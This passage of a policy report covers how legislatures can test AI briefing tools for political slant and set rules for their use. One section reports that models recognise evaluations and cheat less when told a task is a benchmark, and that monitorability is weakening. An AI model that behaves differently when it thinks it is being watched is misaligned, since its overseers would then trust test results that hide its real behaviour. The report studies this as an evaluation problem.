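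Both parties may overlook the same fact, which is one reason to compare the tool's work with a nonpartisan agency's. Testers could give the tool 30 questions that agency analysts have already answered, then mix the two sets of briefings and format them identically so that readers can't tell which is which. They would need to block the tool's access to the agency's briefings, which it might otherwise paraphrase. An independent expert would then list the facts that appear in only one of the two briefings on each question and judge which could have changed a vote. The comparison will also show some omissions by the agency, which would be useful to know.

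A passing result applies only to the version tested. xAI changed Grok's politics within days by rewriting its instructions. A legislature should therefore repeat the main tests after every update, and run a few fixed questions each week in case the supplier updates the tool without announcing it. Small tests will detect only large changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reversals from 1% to 4%, testers would need about 420 pairs before the update and 420 after it.

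### What OpenAI and Anthropic test

AI companies already run tests that a legislature could partly reuse. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October of that year, used about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking, one of the company's own models, graded the answers for five faults:

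- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI found little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount on charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most people don't use ChatGPT for politics. If one response in 100 were political, up to 1% of the political responses could still be biased under that estimate.

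The test left out web search, so it doesn't cover how ChatGPT chooses sources, which is very important in a briefing. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer version. The test's list of faults is still useful. Fu and colleagues adapted it for a panel of three AI judges and released their code.

Anthropic published its test a month later. It sent models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair written from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the model had helped both sides with similar depth and evidence. Llama 4 passed on 66% of pairs, GPT-5 on 89%, Anthropic's two models on 94% and 95%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 97%. Gemini's first place suggests that the grader did not simply favour its own company's models. But the test conditions differed, because Claude had a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed and GPT-5 had no system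 prompt.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on the same 1,350 pairs in September 2026, again using a Claude model as the grader. The model scored 98.3% without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user, which have little to do with briefing.

A thoroughly sycophantic model could get a perfect score for even-handedness, because it would argue equally well for whoever asked. Anthropic separately measures how often answers acknowledge opposing views, which partly addresses this problem. In the 2025 test, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46% of its answers, the highest share of any model, but many of the requests were for one-sided essays, which don't need a counterargument.

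Anthropic released its questions and its instructions to the grader. A legislature could keep the requests to evaluate evidence, drop the requests for jokes, add questions about its own bills, and test the tool it plans to buy. The legislature shouldn't rely on the published scores, because businesses that build products on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values. The questions also cover mainly American politics and allow only one reply each.

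Even an honest company's test of its own models can mislead a buyer, because the company chooses the questions, the definition of bias and the settings, and then trains its models towards the same standard. OpenAI, for example, built its bias evaluation partly for use in training. Scores on such a test are likely to improve over time even if other kinds of slant do not, so a buyer should give more weight to questions the supplier has never seen.

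### AI models as judges

Testers with six weeks of reading to do will want an AI model to do some of it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, a 2026 paper on a dental-hygiene coach, summarises the research on AI judges. Strong judges agreed with people's preferences over 80% of the time on general chat, but judges also recognise and favour their own writing. They seem to favour it partly because it resembles what they would write, so using another company's model as the judge may not eliminate the bias.

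The order in which an AI judge sees two answers can also change its verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order, and the weakest changed 32%. Testers can run every comparison in both orders and have a person review any with inconsistent verdicts.

AI judges can agree with one another and still be wrong, because models can share a mistake. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness in 92% of cases, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed in 85%. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges and three people assessed legal analyses of human-rights cases. When they rated how comprehensive the analyses were, agreement among the AI judges was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while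 agreement among the people was only 0.09. Each AI judge's scores correlated only weakly with the people's average (0.16 to 0.33), though the people disagreed so much that their average is an unreliable standard too. A test for omissions has to grade comprehensiveness, and neither group did that reliably with a general score. Checking each briefing against a list of specific facts, written in advance, would give both less room to disagree.

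Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked. A member of the party that got the inadequate answer would probably have noticed.

AI judges do better at comparing averages. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of answers about international conflicts, two AI judges led to the same statistical conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. On typical pairs of answers, Claude agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other (0.69 against 0.81), but it did worse when the sample included difficult pairs. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) also found that AI judges followed the overall trend in people's ratings of bias, while people struggled to rate single answers consistently.

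Adding AI judges helps little if they make the same errors, which is also a problem when offices share a model. A majority of three independent judges, each right 80% of the time, would be right about 90% of the time. A correlation of 0.5 between the judges would lower that to about 82%, according to the formula in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*.

A sensible compromise is to have AI judges screen all the pairs, while people read every pair the judges flag and a random sample of those they pass. Testers can use the sample to estimate how many reversals the judges miss and adjust the results. If the judges miss a fifth of real reversals, finding none in 300 pairs puts the true rate below about 1.25%, compared with 1% if they missed none.

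### Technical remedies

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that the simplest remedy for a tool that adapts its evidence to the asker, telling it not to, doesn't work reliably. They wrote 60 disputes, such as two flatmates arguing about dirty dishes, and gave the model both sides' accounts. They changed only the order of the accounts and which one was labelled as the user's. They measured the label's effect in log-odds, where zero means no effect and a positive number means the model favoured the user.

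GPT-4.1 started with a score of 9.3, meaning it was biased towards the user. Telling it not to be sycophantic moved the score to −5.9, a bias towards the other person. Telling it to ignore which side was the user's, or to answer as if it didn't know, left it biased towards the user. Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller model in the study, started at 16.1 and stayed above 11 under every instruction tested.

Hiding the information works better, but only if the model never receives it. In another experiment, on decisions such as loans and promotions, Christian and Mazor gave the models a description of a person and then a version without race or gender, and told them to consider only the second. The models' answers then differed more from those of a model that had seen only the second version than they did with no intervention.

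Christian and Mazor therefore tried self-blinding, in which a fresh copy of the model answers a version of the question without the biasing details. For the disputes, the copy read about "Person D" and "Person Q", and the original model then saw the copy's verdict. This reduced sycophancy much more than any instruction did, but GPT-4.1 still accepted the copy's verdict more often when it favoured the user (83% of the time) than when it didn't (76%). In these disputes, the models rarely consulted a copy unprompted, and when they did, they often gave it too little information.

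A briefing tool could avoid both problems if its software always removed the member's name, party and stored notes, and showed the office the blinded answer directly. A second step could then add what matters to that member, such as rural bus routes, without rewriting the evidence. Blinding doesn't remove loaded wording from the question. The software could propose a neutral rewording for the staffer to approve, although a model that rewrites questions can add its own slant. Christian and Mazor tested two older models on one-word verdicts about private disputes, so a legislature would need to repeat the swap tests with blinding on.

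Giving the tool a moderate persona is less promising, since Fu and colleagues found that personas shifted a model's starting position more than they reduced its sycophancy. System prompts may still help with a fixed slant. Harrison reports that users trusted many models' answers more when the models were prompted to be neutral, and Anthropic says its system prompt can substantially affect Claude's even-handedness.

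Staff can easily compare several models, and Helming and Marsh include this step in their example of a good workflow. A staffer can use disagreements between models to decide what to check more closely. Agreement is less informative, since all five models in the Japanese election study steered left-leaning voters to the same party.

A legislature could also restrict the tool to a fixed set of documents, such as agency reports, hearing transcripts and journals it has licensed. Citations would be easier to check, and a lobby group could no longer influence briefings just by publishing free reports. But whoever chose the documents could slant every briefing, and the model would still select what to use from them. Testers can measure how much the choice of documents matters by removing one group's documents and asking the same question again. If the argument for a crop-insurance subsidy disappears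 along with the insurers' reports, the briefing should mention that the argument depends on them. No published trial seems to have tested whether fixed document sets make policy briefings less slanted, so the case for them is weaker than for blinding.

### What a clean result can miss

A balanced tool can still be wrong. If it gave every office a $2 billion cost estimate for a transit pass when the official estimate was $7.2 billion, it would pass every swap test. Supporters and opponents might both find their arguments in the briefing. Only the citation check or the comparison with agency work would be likely to catch the error.

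Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites UK government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, and criticises Anthropic for not reporting whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

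A small experiment suggests that a model's behavior can change a lot when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed. This was a quick test of cheating in a single setting, and nobody has shown that models hide political slant in the same way. But if a briefing tool recognized a legislature's tests and reduced its slant by the same proportion, the tests would show only about a fifth of the slant.

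A model's written reasoning may not show whether it has recognized that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. Their work concerns AI agents that carry out long tasks, and a briefing tool that searches for sources and drafts a memo is a simple example.

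The best precaution is to make tests look like ordinary work. Testers can use real questions from offices, which don't resemble a political quiz, and send them from normal staff accounts, a few at a time, on working days.

Random sampling is least likely to catch a slant that affects only one bill. If 0.5% of offices' questions concern that bill, a random sample of 300 questions has a 22% chance of including none of them. Even if one or two appear, they will barely change the averages. Before a close vote, testers should check the bill separately by asking several dozen differently worded questions about it and having specialists from both parties read the answers.

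## Rules for legislatures that use AI briefing tools

A legislature that has tested a briefing tool still has to decide who controls it, how staff should use it and what records they keep. There is plenty of guidance on these questions, but hardly anyone has measured its effects in a working legislature.

### Who runs the tool

| Arrangement | Example | Who can write standing instructions | Who might see an office's questions |
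|---|---|---|---|
| Each office buys its own | ChatGPT subscriptions in the House | The supplier and the office | The supplier |
| The chamber licenses a product | Copilot in the House | The supplier and the chamber's administrators | The supplier and the administrators |
| A research agency runs one | The platform proposed for CRS | The agency and any outside supplier | The agency and any outside supplier |
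| The legislature owns a platform | The European Parliament's EPGenAI Hub | The legislature's administrators and the model suppliers | The administrators, and the suppliers unless the legislature hosts the models itself |

When offices buy their own AI tools, the majority party can't influence the other party's briefings through a shared tool. But this doesn't guarantee variety, since most of the House's AI spending goes to ChatGPT. Stan (2026), in *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT*, argues that Congress picked a supplier before writing any rules for AI. An office with three subscriptions also can't make OpenAI announce its updates, and has nobody who can spend six weeks testing the tool.

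A chamber can negotiate better terms, but it may take too long to approve new tools. Wilson told appropriators that House security reviews of new technology often take over a year and that some applications never get a formal reply. A minor update goes through the same process as a tool that handles constituents' data. Central approval can also leave lawmakers without the technology they are trying to regulate. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Senate offices can use chatbots but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the AI safety debate.

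Low introductory prices encourage legislatures to commit to one supplier, but the price can rise once staff rely on the product. The executive branch got ChatGPT for $1 and Grok for $0.42 per agency (Hickok 2026, *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*). Wilson proposed a $650,000 trial fund for eight agencies that support Congress, including $250,000 for CBO and $100,000 for CRS, so they could compare at least two platforms before committing to one.

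The AI platform proposed for CRS would cost $5.4 million, nearly 50 times the House's identifiable AI spending in a year, though it would also help organise the Library of Congress's collections. Bloomberg Government reported that the acting Librarian, Robert Newlen, warned that "without an AI platform of our own, we will be left behind". An in-house platform could keep members' questions inside an institution that already handles confidential requests.

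Wilson objects that custom models bought through multiyear contracts will be out of date on delivery. This is a good argument against building a model but a weaker one against a platform that can switch between commercial models. Wilson also points out that Newlen told appropriators CRS can't tolerate a single invented fact or bad citation. No AI system is guaranteed to be free of such errors, so an expensive platform might sit unused. CRS could avoid this by letting analysts use AI drafts and holding their finished work to its usual standard.

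A legislature that owns its platform can also run open-weight models on its own servers. Members' questions then stay in-house, and the model changes only when the legislature changes it, so test results stay valid for longer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes a letter in which over 230 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, argued that open-weight models help users avoid dependence on one provider. In the POLI-SHIFT tests, however, loaded words reversed open-weight models' answers about four times as often as those of closed models.

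The main danger of a shared tool is that whoever controls it can influence everyone's briefings. If the majority's leaders instructed it to open each briefing with the cost to taxpayers, opposition offices would also receive briefings that began with the majority's favourite argument. A legislature could require both main parties to approve changes to the shared instructions and document collection, and let every member see the current and previous versions. If the parties disagreed, the old instructions would stay in force. The rules would need to let technical staff make urgent repairs without this approval, provided they reported them the same day. The nearest precedent is the evenly divided board that ran the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), but no legislature seems to have tried this with an AI tool.

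Some useful contract terms already exist. In October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing, issued a standard clause for AI contracts. Suppliers must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias or reduces the truthfulness of answers, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government may run its own tests and suspend the model at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service.

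A legislature should go further and ask for notice of every change before it takes effect, so that testers have time to repeat their main tests. A bill can pass in less than seven days, and the supplier is the first to judge which changes are material.

### AlgorithmWatch's seven steps

Whoever owns the tool, staff still have to decide what to do with its answers. Helming and Marsh wrote AlgorithmWatch's June 2026 guidelines because many existing guides tell people to check a chatbot's output without explaining what to look for beyond factual errors and obvious discrimination. They want staff to treat each answer as a first draft that reflects choices somebody else made, and to show how they challenged or accepted those choices. Their procedure has seven steps:

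1. Decide whether the chatbot could affect the goal, whose interests count, the explanation of causes, the options or the reasons for a recommendation. If unsure, assume that it could.
2. Name one owner, who answers for how the chatbot is used, and another person to check the work.
3. Make sure both understand how a chatbot can narrow or steer a conclusion.
4. Have the owner challenge the answers by varying the prompts, asking for objections and consulting people and sources outside the chatbot.
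5. Have the owner write a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what they accepted or doubted, and which other ways of seeing the issue they considered.
6. Have the checker read the record and send the work back if the challenge was inadequate.
7. Meet as a team from time to time to review samples of the work and look for recurring problems.

Helming and Marsh illustrate the steps with an invented transport department. Before opening a chatbot, an official called Alex lists the groups that congestion policy affects, their interests and the likely trade-offs. Alex sends the list to a manager, Morgan, and marks anything added later. Morgan can then see whether the chatbot changed how Alex saw the problem, which Morgan couldn't tell from a finished memo.

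Later, Alex notices that every prompt has asked for arguments for an option, and starts asking how commuters and small businesses would criticise it. Morgan plans to ask outside experts for their own proposals before mentioning the department's shortlist, so that it doesn't limit the discussion. The team reviews six briefs and finds that they mention retailers and disability groups only when somebody asked about them.

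Alex's list is probably the most valuable part of the procedure, because it takes only a few minutes and gives the checker something to compare with the chatbot's answer. The list is less useful if Alex knows little about the subject. For example, an aide who has never worked on water policy wouldn't think to list the grant that the lead-pipe bill abolishes.

### CRAFT and guidance for parliaments

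The CRAFT principles (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency) are more general. Fourie and colleagues put control first, meaning that policymakers choose the model, data and infrastructure themselves and can still work without the model. Rigour means checking its output against original sources and with human experts. Accountability requires a named person to answer for each decision the model contributed to. For fairness, staff identify groups and views that the model may have under-represented, then look for information about them elsewhere.

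Transparency, the last principle, requires more disclosure as the model's role grows. An office that used AI only to correct grammar would need to say very little, but if AI suggested the three options in a memo, the office should say so in the memo. Fourie and colleagues follow their own rule, disclosing that a language model helped them gather and synthesise sources, critique and edit the paper, and draft its summary table. They support disclosure because they think people need to understand how a policy came about before they can accept it as legitimate. They reject the idea that undisclosed use is plagiarism, because a model isn't an author.

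The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), which has 183 national parliaments as members, published *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* in December 2024. Its main recommendations include starting with small pilot projects, choosing uses with clear benefits and manageable risks, and training people to understand AI (Inter-Parliamentary Union, 2024). In a checklist, the IPU also asks parliaments to set rules for disclosing AI use in legislative work. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2024) published its own guidelines in July 2024, with help from more than 20 parliamentary scholars and practitioners.

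Parliaments have since made a broader commitment by adopting the Kuala Lumpur Declaration on responsible AI in November 2025, according to Digital Watch's *IPU webinar explores parliamentary action on AI*. An IPU committee motion of April 2026 asked members to carry out its recommendations and share what they learn (Inter-Parliamentary Union, 2026). Sharing results could be particularly useful because few parliaments can afford large trials.

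### What a human reviewer can catch

The IPU recommends "robust human oversight", and many other guides ask for a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the AI system's work before anyone acts on it. To notice what a memo leaves out, the reviewer needs to know something about the subject and see the original question, the chatbot's answer, its sources and the owner's earlier list.

Helming and Marsh warn that reviewers may approve work without examining it closely, or accept an argument because it sounds convincing. When several people review a memo, each may assume another will catch the problems. Careless approval becomes more likely as a tool makes fewer obvious mistakes.

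*A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* (2026) used a simulation to study how review weakens. Four open-source language models played officials who reviewed an algorithm's recommendations on welfare claims, and made 16,070 decisions. In routine cases, the simulated officials corrected fewer of the algorithm's errors when they saw its recommendation first than when they formed a provisional judgement first. The drop ranged from 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points, depending on the model. For example, if officials who judged first corrected 70 out of 100 errors, those who saw the recommendation first would correct 27 to 53.

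These numbers don't apply to people, and the study presents its results only as evidence of the direction of the effects, not their size. Language models can be swayed by earlier text in ways that people aren't, and the simulation used a mathematical formula to represent how the officials' attention and trust changed. The simulation is more useful as a reason to run a cheap experiment. A legislature could ask half of a group of aides to list the options on a bill before reading an AI briefing, and the other half to read the briefing first, then count how many options missing from the briefing each half notices.

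In the simulation, greater accuracy in routine cases also made the officials rely more on the algorithm in unusual ones, but only if they saw its recommendation before making their own judgment. If people behave the same way, judging first would become more valuable as AI tools improve.

An approval form that asks reviewers to justify only their objections could discourage objections, as having to type corrections did in Beck and colleagues' trial. Asking for a sentence of explanation for approvals too would even out the effort. Offices could also plant a few memos with known omissions to measure how many their reviewers catch. This might not make reviewers more careful, since early exposure to errors didn't have that effect in the trial.

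The evidence for the main rules is uneven:

| Rule | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Form a view before reading the AI's answer | A simulation in which AI models played the reviewers |
| Hide the asker's identity from the model | Worked in tests of two older models on private disputes |
| Warn users about bias | Experiments on people, with mixed results |
| Have a person check the output | People caught most swapped digits but few errors that required knowledge of the rules |
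| Name an owner and keep a short record | Judgement; no trial on policy briefings |
| Disclose AI use in proportion to its role | Judgement; no trial on policy briefings |
| Require both parties to approve shared instructions | Judgement, based on how nonpartisan agencies work |

### Records and confidential questions

A full log of prompts and answers would make it much easier to find out how a chatbot influenced a decision. It would also show what a member didn't know, which compromises the member was considering and perhaps which colleague the member planned to oppose. The executive branch faces a similar risk, and GSA's contract clause defines a category of usage records that could reveal the government's priorities or methods.

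The executive branch is already arguing about which AI records to keep. Two senior House Democrats are pressing for records of President Trump's chatbot use (Dille, 2026, *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*). In August 2026, the National Archives advised agencies that they don't have to keep records of AI used for "personal convenience" (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). That exemption is reasonable for rewording an email, but an official might also apply it to thinking through a decision with a chatbot, which is the use most likely to affect policy.

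Congress can make its own rules for its offices. As a compromise, it could have each office keep its full logs privately for a fixed period, while the short record that Helming and Marsh recommend stays with the memo. The contract would bar the supplier from keeping the questions. If testers found a serious error, the chamber could publish the faulty answer and let offices search their own logs for it, so nobody would need a central list of what members had asked.

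Stricter logging might make records less complete, because staff who expect rivals or reporters to read their prompts could switch to personal accounts. Restrictions in the European Parliament similarly didn't stop members from using public chatbots. If staff did switch, their confidential questions would be stored on services the legislature doesn't control.

Disclosure rules can avoid some of this problem by applying only to documents that other people rely on. A member who asks a model what a tariff is shouldn't have to disclose it, but a memo that goes to the whole committee should name the model and describe what it contributed. This label may not protect readers from slant, because warnings have had mixed results, but it would let the chair see when three memos reaching the same conclusion came from the same model.

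### Deadlines and staff who can work without the tool

Helming and Marsh's procedure applies to nearly every policy briefing, because nearly all of them affect which options a member considers. They want offices to plan time for checks even when work is urgent. Suppose an office produces 24 briefings a week and its checker has four hours. The checker could spend ten minutes on each, enough to confirm a few figures, or an hour on each of the four that matter most for upcoming votes. The second choice is probably better, provided the office marks the other 20 as unchecked.

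Offices can also do some of the work of checking AI summaries in advance. A committee's specialist could keep a list of the facts that matter for bills on water or pensions and the groups those bills usually affect. An aide could then compare a chatbot's summary with the list in a few minutes, even on the night before a vote.

The CRAFT principle of control requires an office to remain able to work without the model. An office could test this by preparing one briefing a month without AI and recording how long the work took and what the briefing missed. The exercise would also give new staff some practice at finding sources and weighing evidence.

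A legislature also has to pay people who can do this work. Wilson requested $1 million for an independent House office whose first six employees would train staff to use AI. At that cost per person, the $5.4 million for the Library's platform would pay for about 32 people for a year. The platform might be the better purchase if it lets hundreds of CRS staff work faster, but a legislature that funds it by cutting analysts would lose the people best able to check its output. Training aides to use AI doesn't replace those analysts, because it doesn't teach the aides about policy subjects such as pensions.

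### Who may define neutrality

Most legislators would agree that a briefing tool should be neutral, but they may disagree on what that means. The US government has tried to define neutrality for the AI models that executive agencies buy, through two principles in President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order also bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into models unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

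The order doesn't cover Congress. But suppliers sell similar models to both branches, so its definition could still affect the tools that members use.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. They must ask suppliers for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, user guides and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, including tests that use pairs of political prompts. Because these additional items are optional, an agency can buy a model without seeing the best evidence about its slant. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

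Representative Harriet Hageman introduced the *Fair Artificial Intelligence Realization Act of 2025* (House of Representatives, 2025) to write almost the same principles into law. The bill also covers only executive agencies and excludes GAO by name. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Fair Artificial Intelligence Realization (FAIR) Act of 2025*, lists one Republican cosponsor and no action since the bill's introduction.

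Supporters argue that taxpayers shouldn't buy tools that put an agenda before facts. *Congresswoman Harriet Hageman Introduces the FAIR Act* (2025), published by her office, cites images from Google's Gemini that showed America's Founding Fathers as racially diverse. This is a fair example of accuracy being sacrificed, and a buyer can reasonably refuse such a product.

The order and the bill are flawed because they name one side's ideas as the example of dogma. The order's description of DEI includes the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. A neutral briefing on a discrimination bill would have to explain both, because many supporters rely on them and many opponents dispute them, but a supplier worried about losing a contract might leave them out. The Office of Management and Budget dropped the words "such as DEI" when it restated the principle, but the FAIR Act kept the example.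 A later administration could name a conservative idea instead.

The ban on built-in judgements also does not cover some kinds of steering. A sycophantic model might comply with it, because the user's views prompt its partisan answers. A model whose slant nobody intended, such as those that favoured the Japanese Communist Party, might also comply.

Hickok supports the aim of unbiased government AI but thinks the guidance relies too heavily on suppliers' assessments of their own products. The guidance calls for changes to existing contracts only where practicable, although most major suppliers already had contracts. Hickok also objects that complaints usually go to the supplier. The guidance partly addresses this by requiring agencies to set up their own process for reporting violations, but it doesn't require them to publish the reports. Hickok's strongest example is Grok, which the Pentagon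 kept offering to over three million personnel after campaigners complained that it repeated Holocaust-denial talking points.

Contractors have a different complaint. An industry coalition told GSA that companies reselling someone else's model can't guarantee its neutrality, and other firms called the "unbiased AI principles" too vague. GSA's October clause mostly dropped that phrase and the ban on partisan judgements. It instead requires suppliers to make "reasonable efforts" to design models that answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The written standard is now less specific, but officials kept much of their power because the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), contract templates that the Pentagon issued the same month still use both of the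 order's principles.

A legislature could define neutrality by what a tool does instead of listing forbidden ideas. The tool would have to give every office the same account of the evidence, include each side's strongest arguments that survive a fact-check, and show its instructions and sources. Swap tests and readers from opposing parties can check much of this. A group with equal numbers from the main parties could approve the standard, and smaller parties could have the right to submit arguments the tool has missed.

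Such a group would still disagree about which claims are settled. If it decided these disputes by vote, members could bargain over facts. It would be safer to let analysts at the research agency assess the evidence and publish their reasons, so that a party could challenge a specific judgement.
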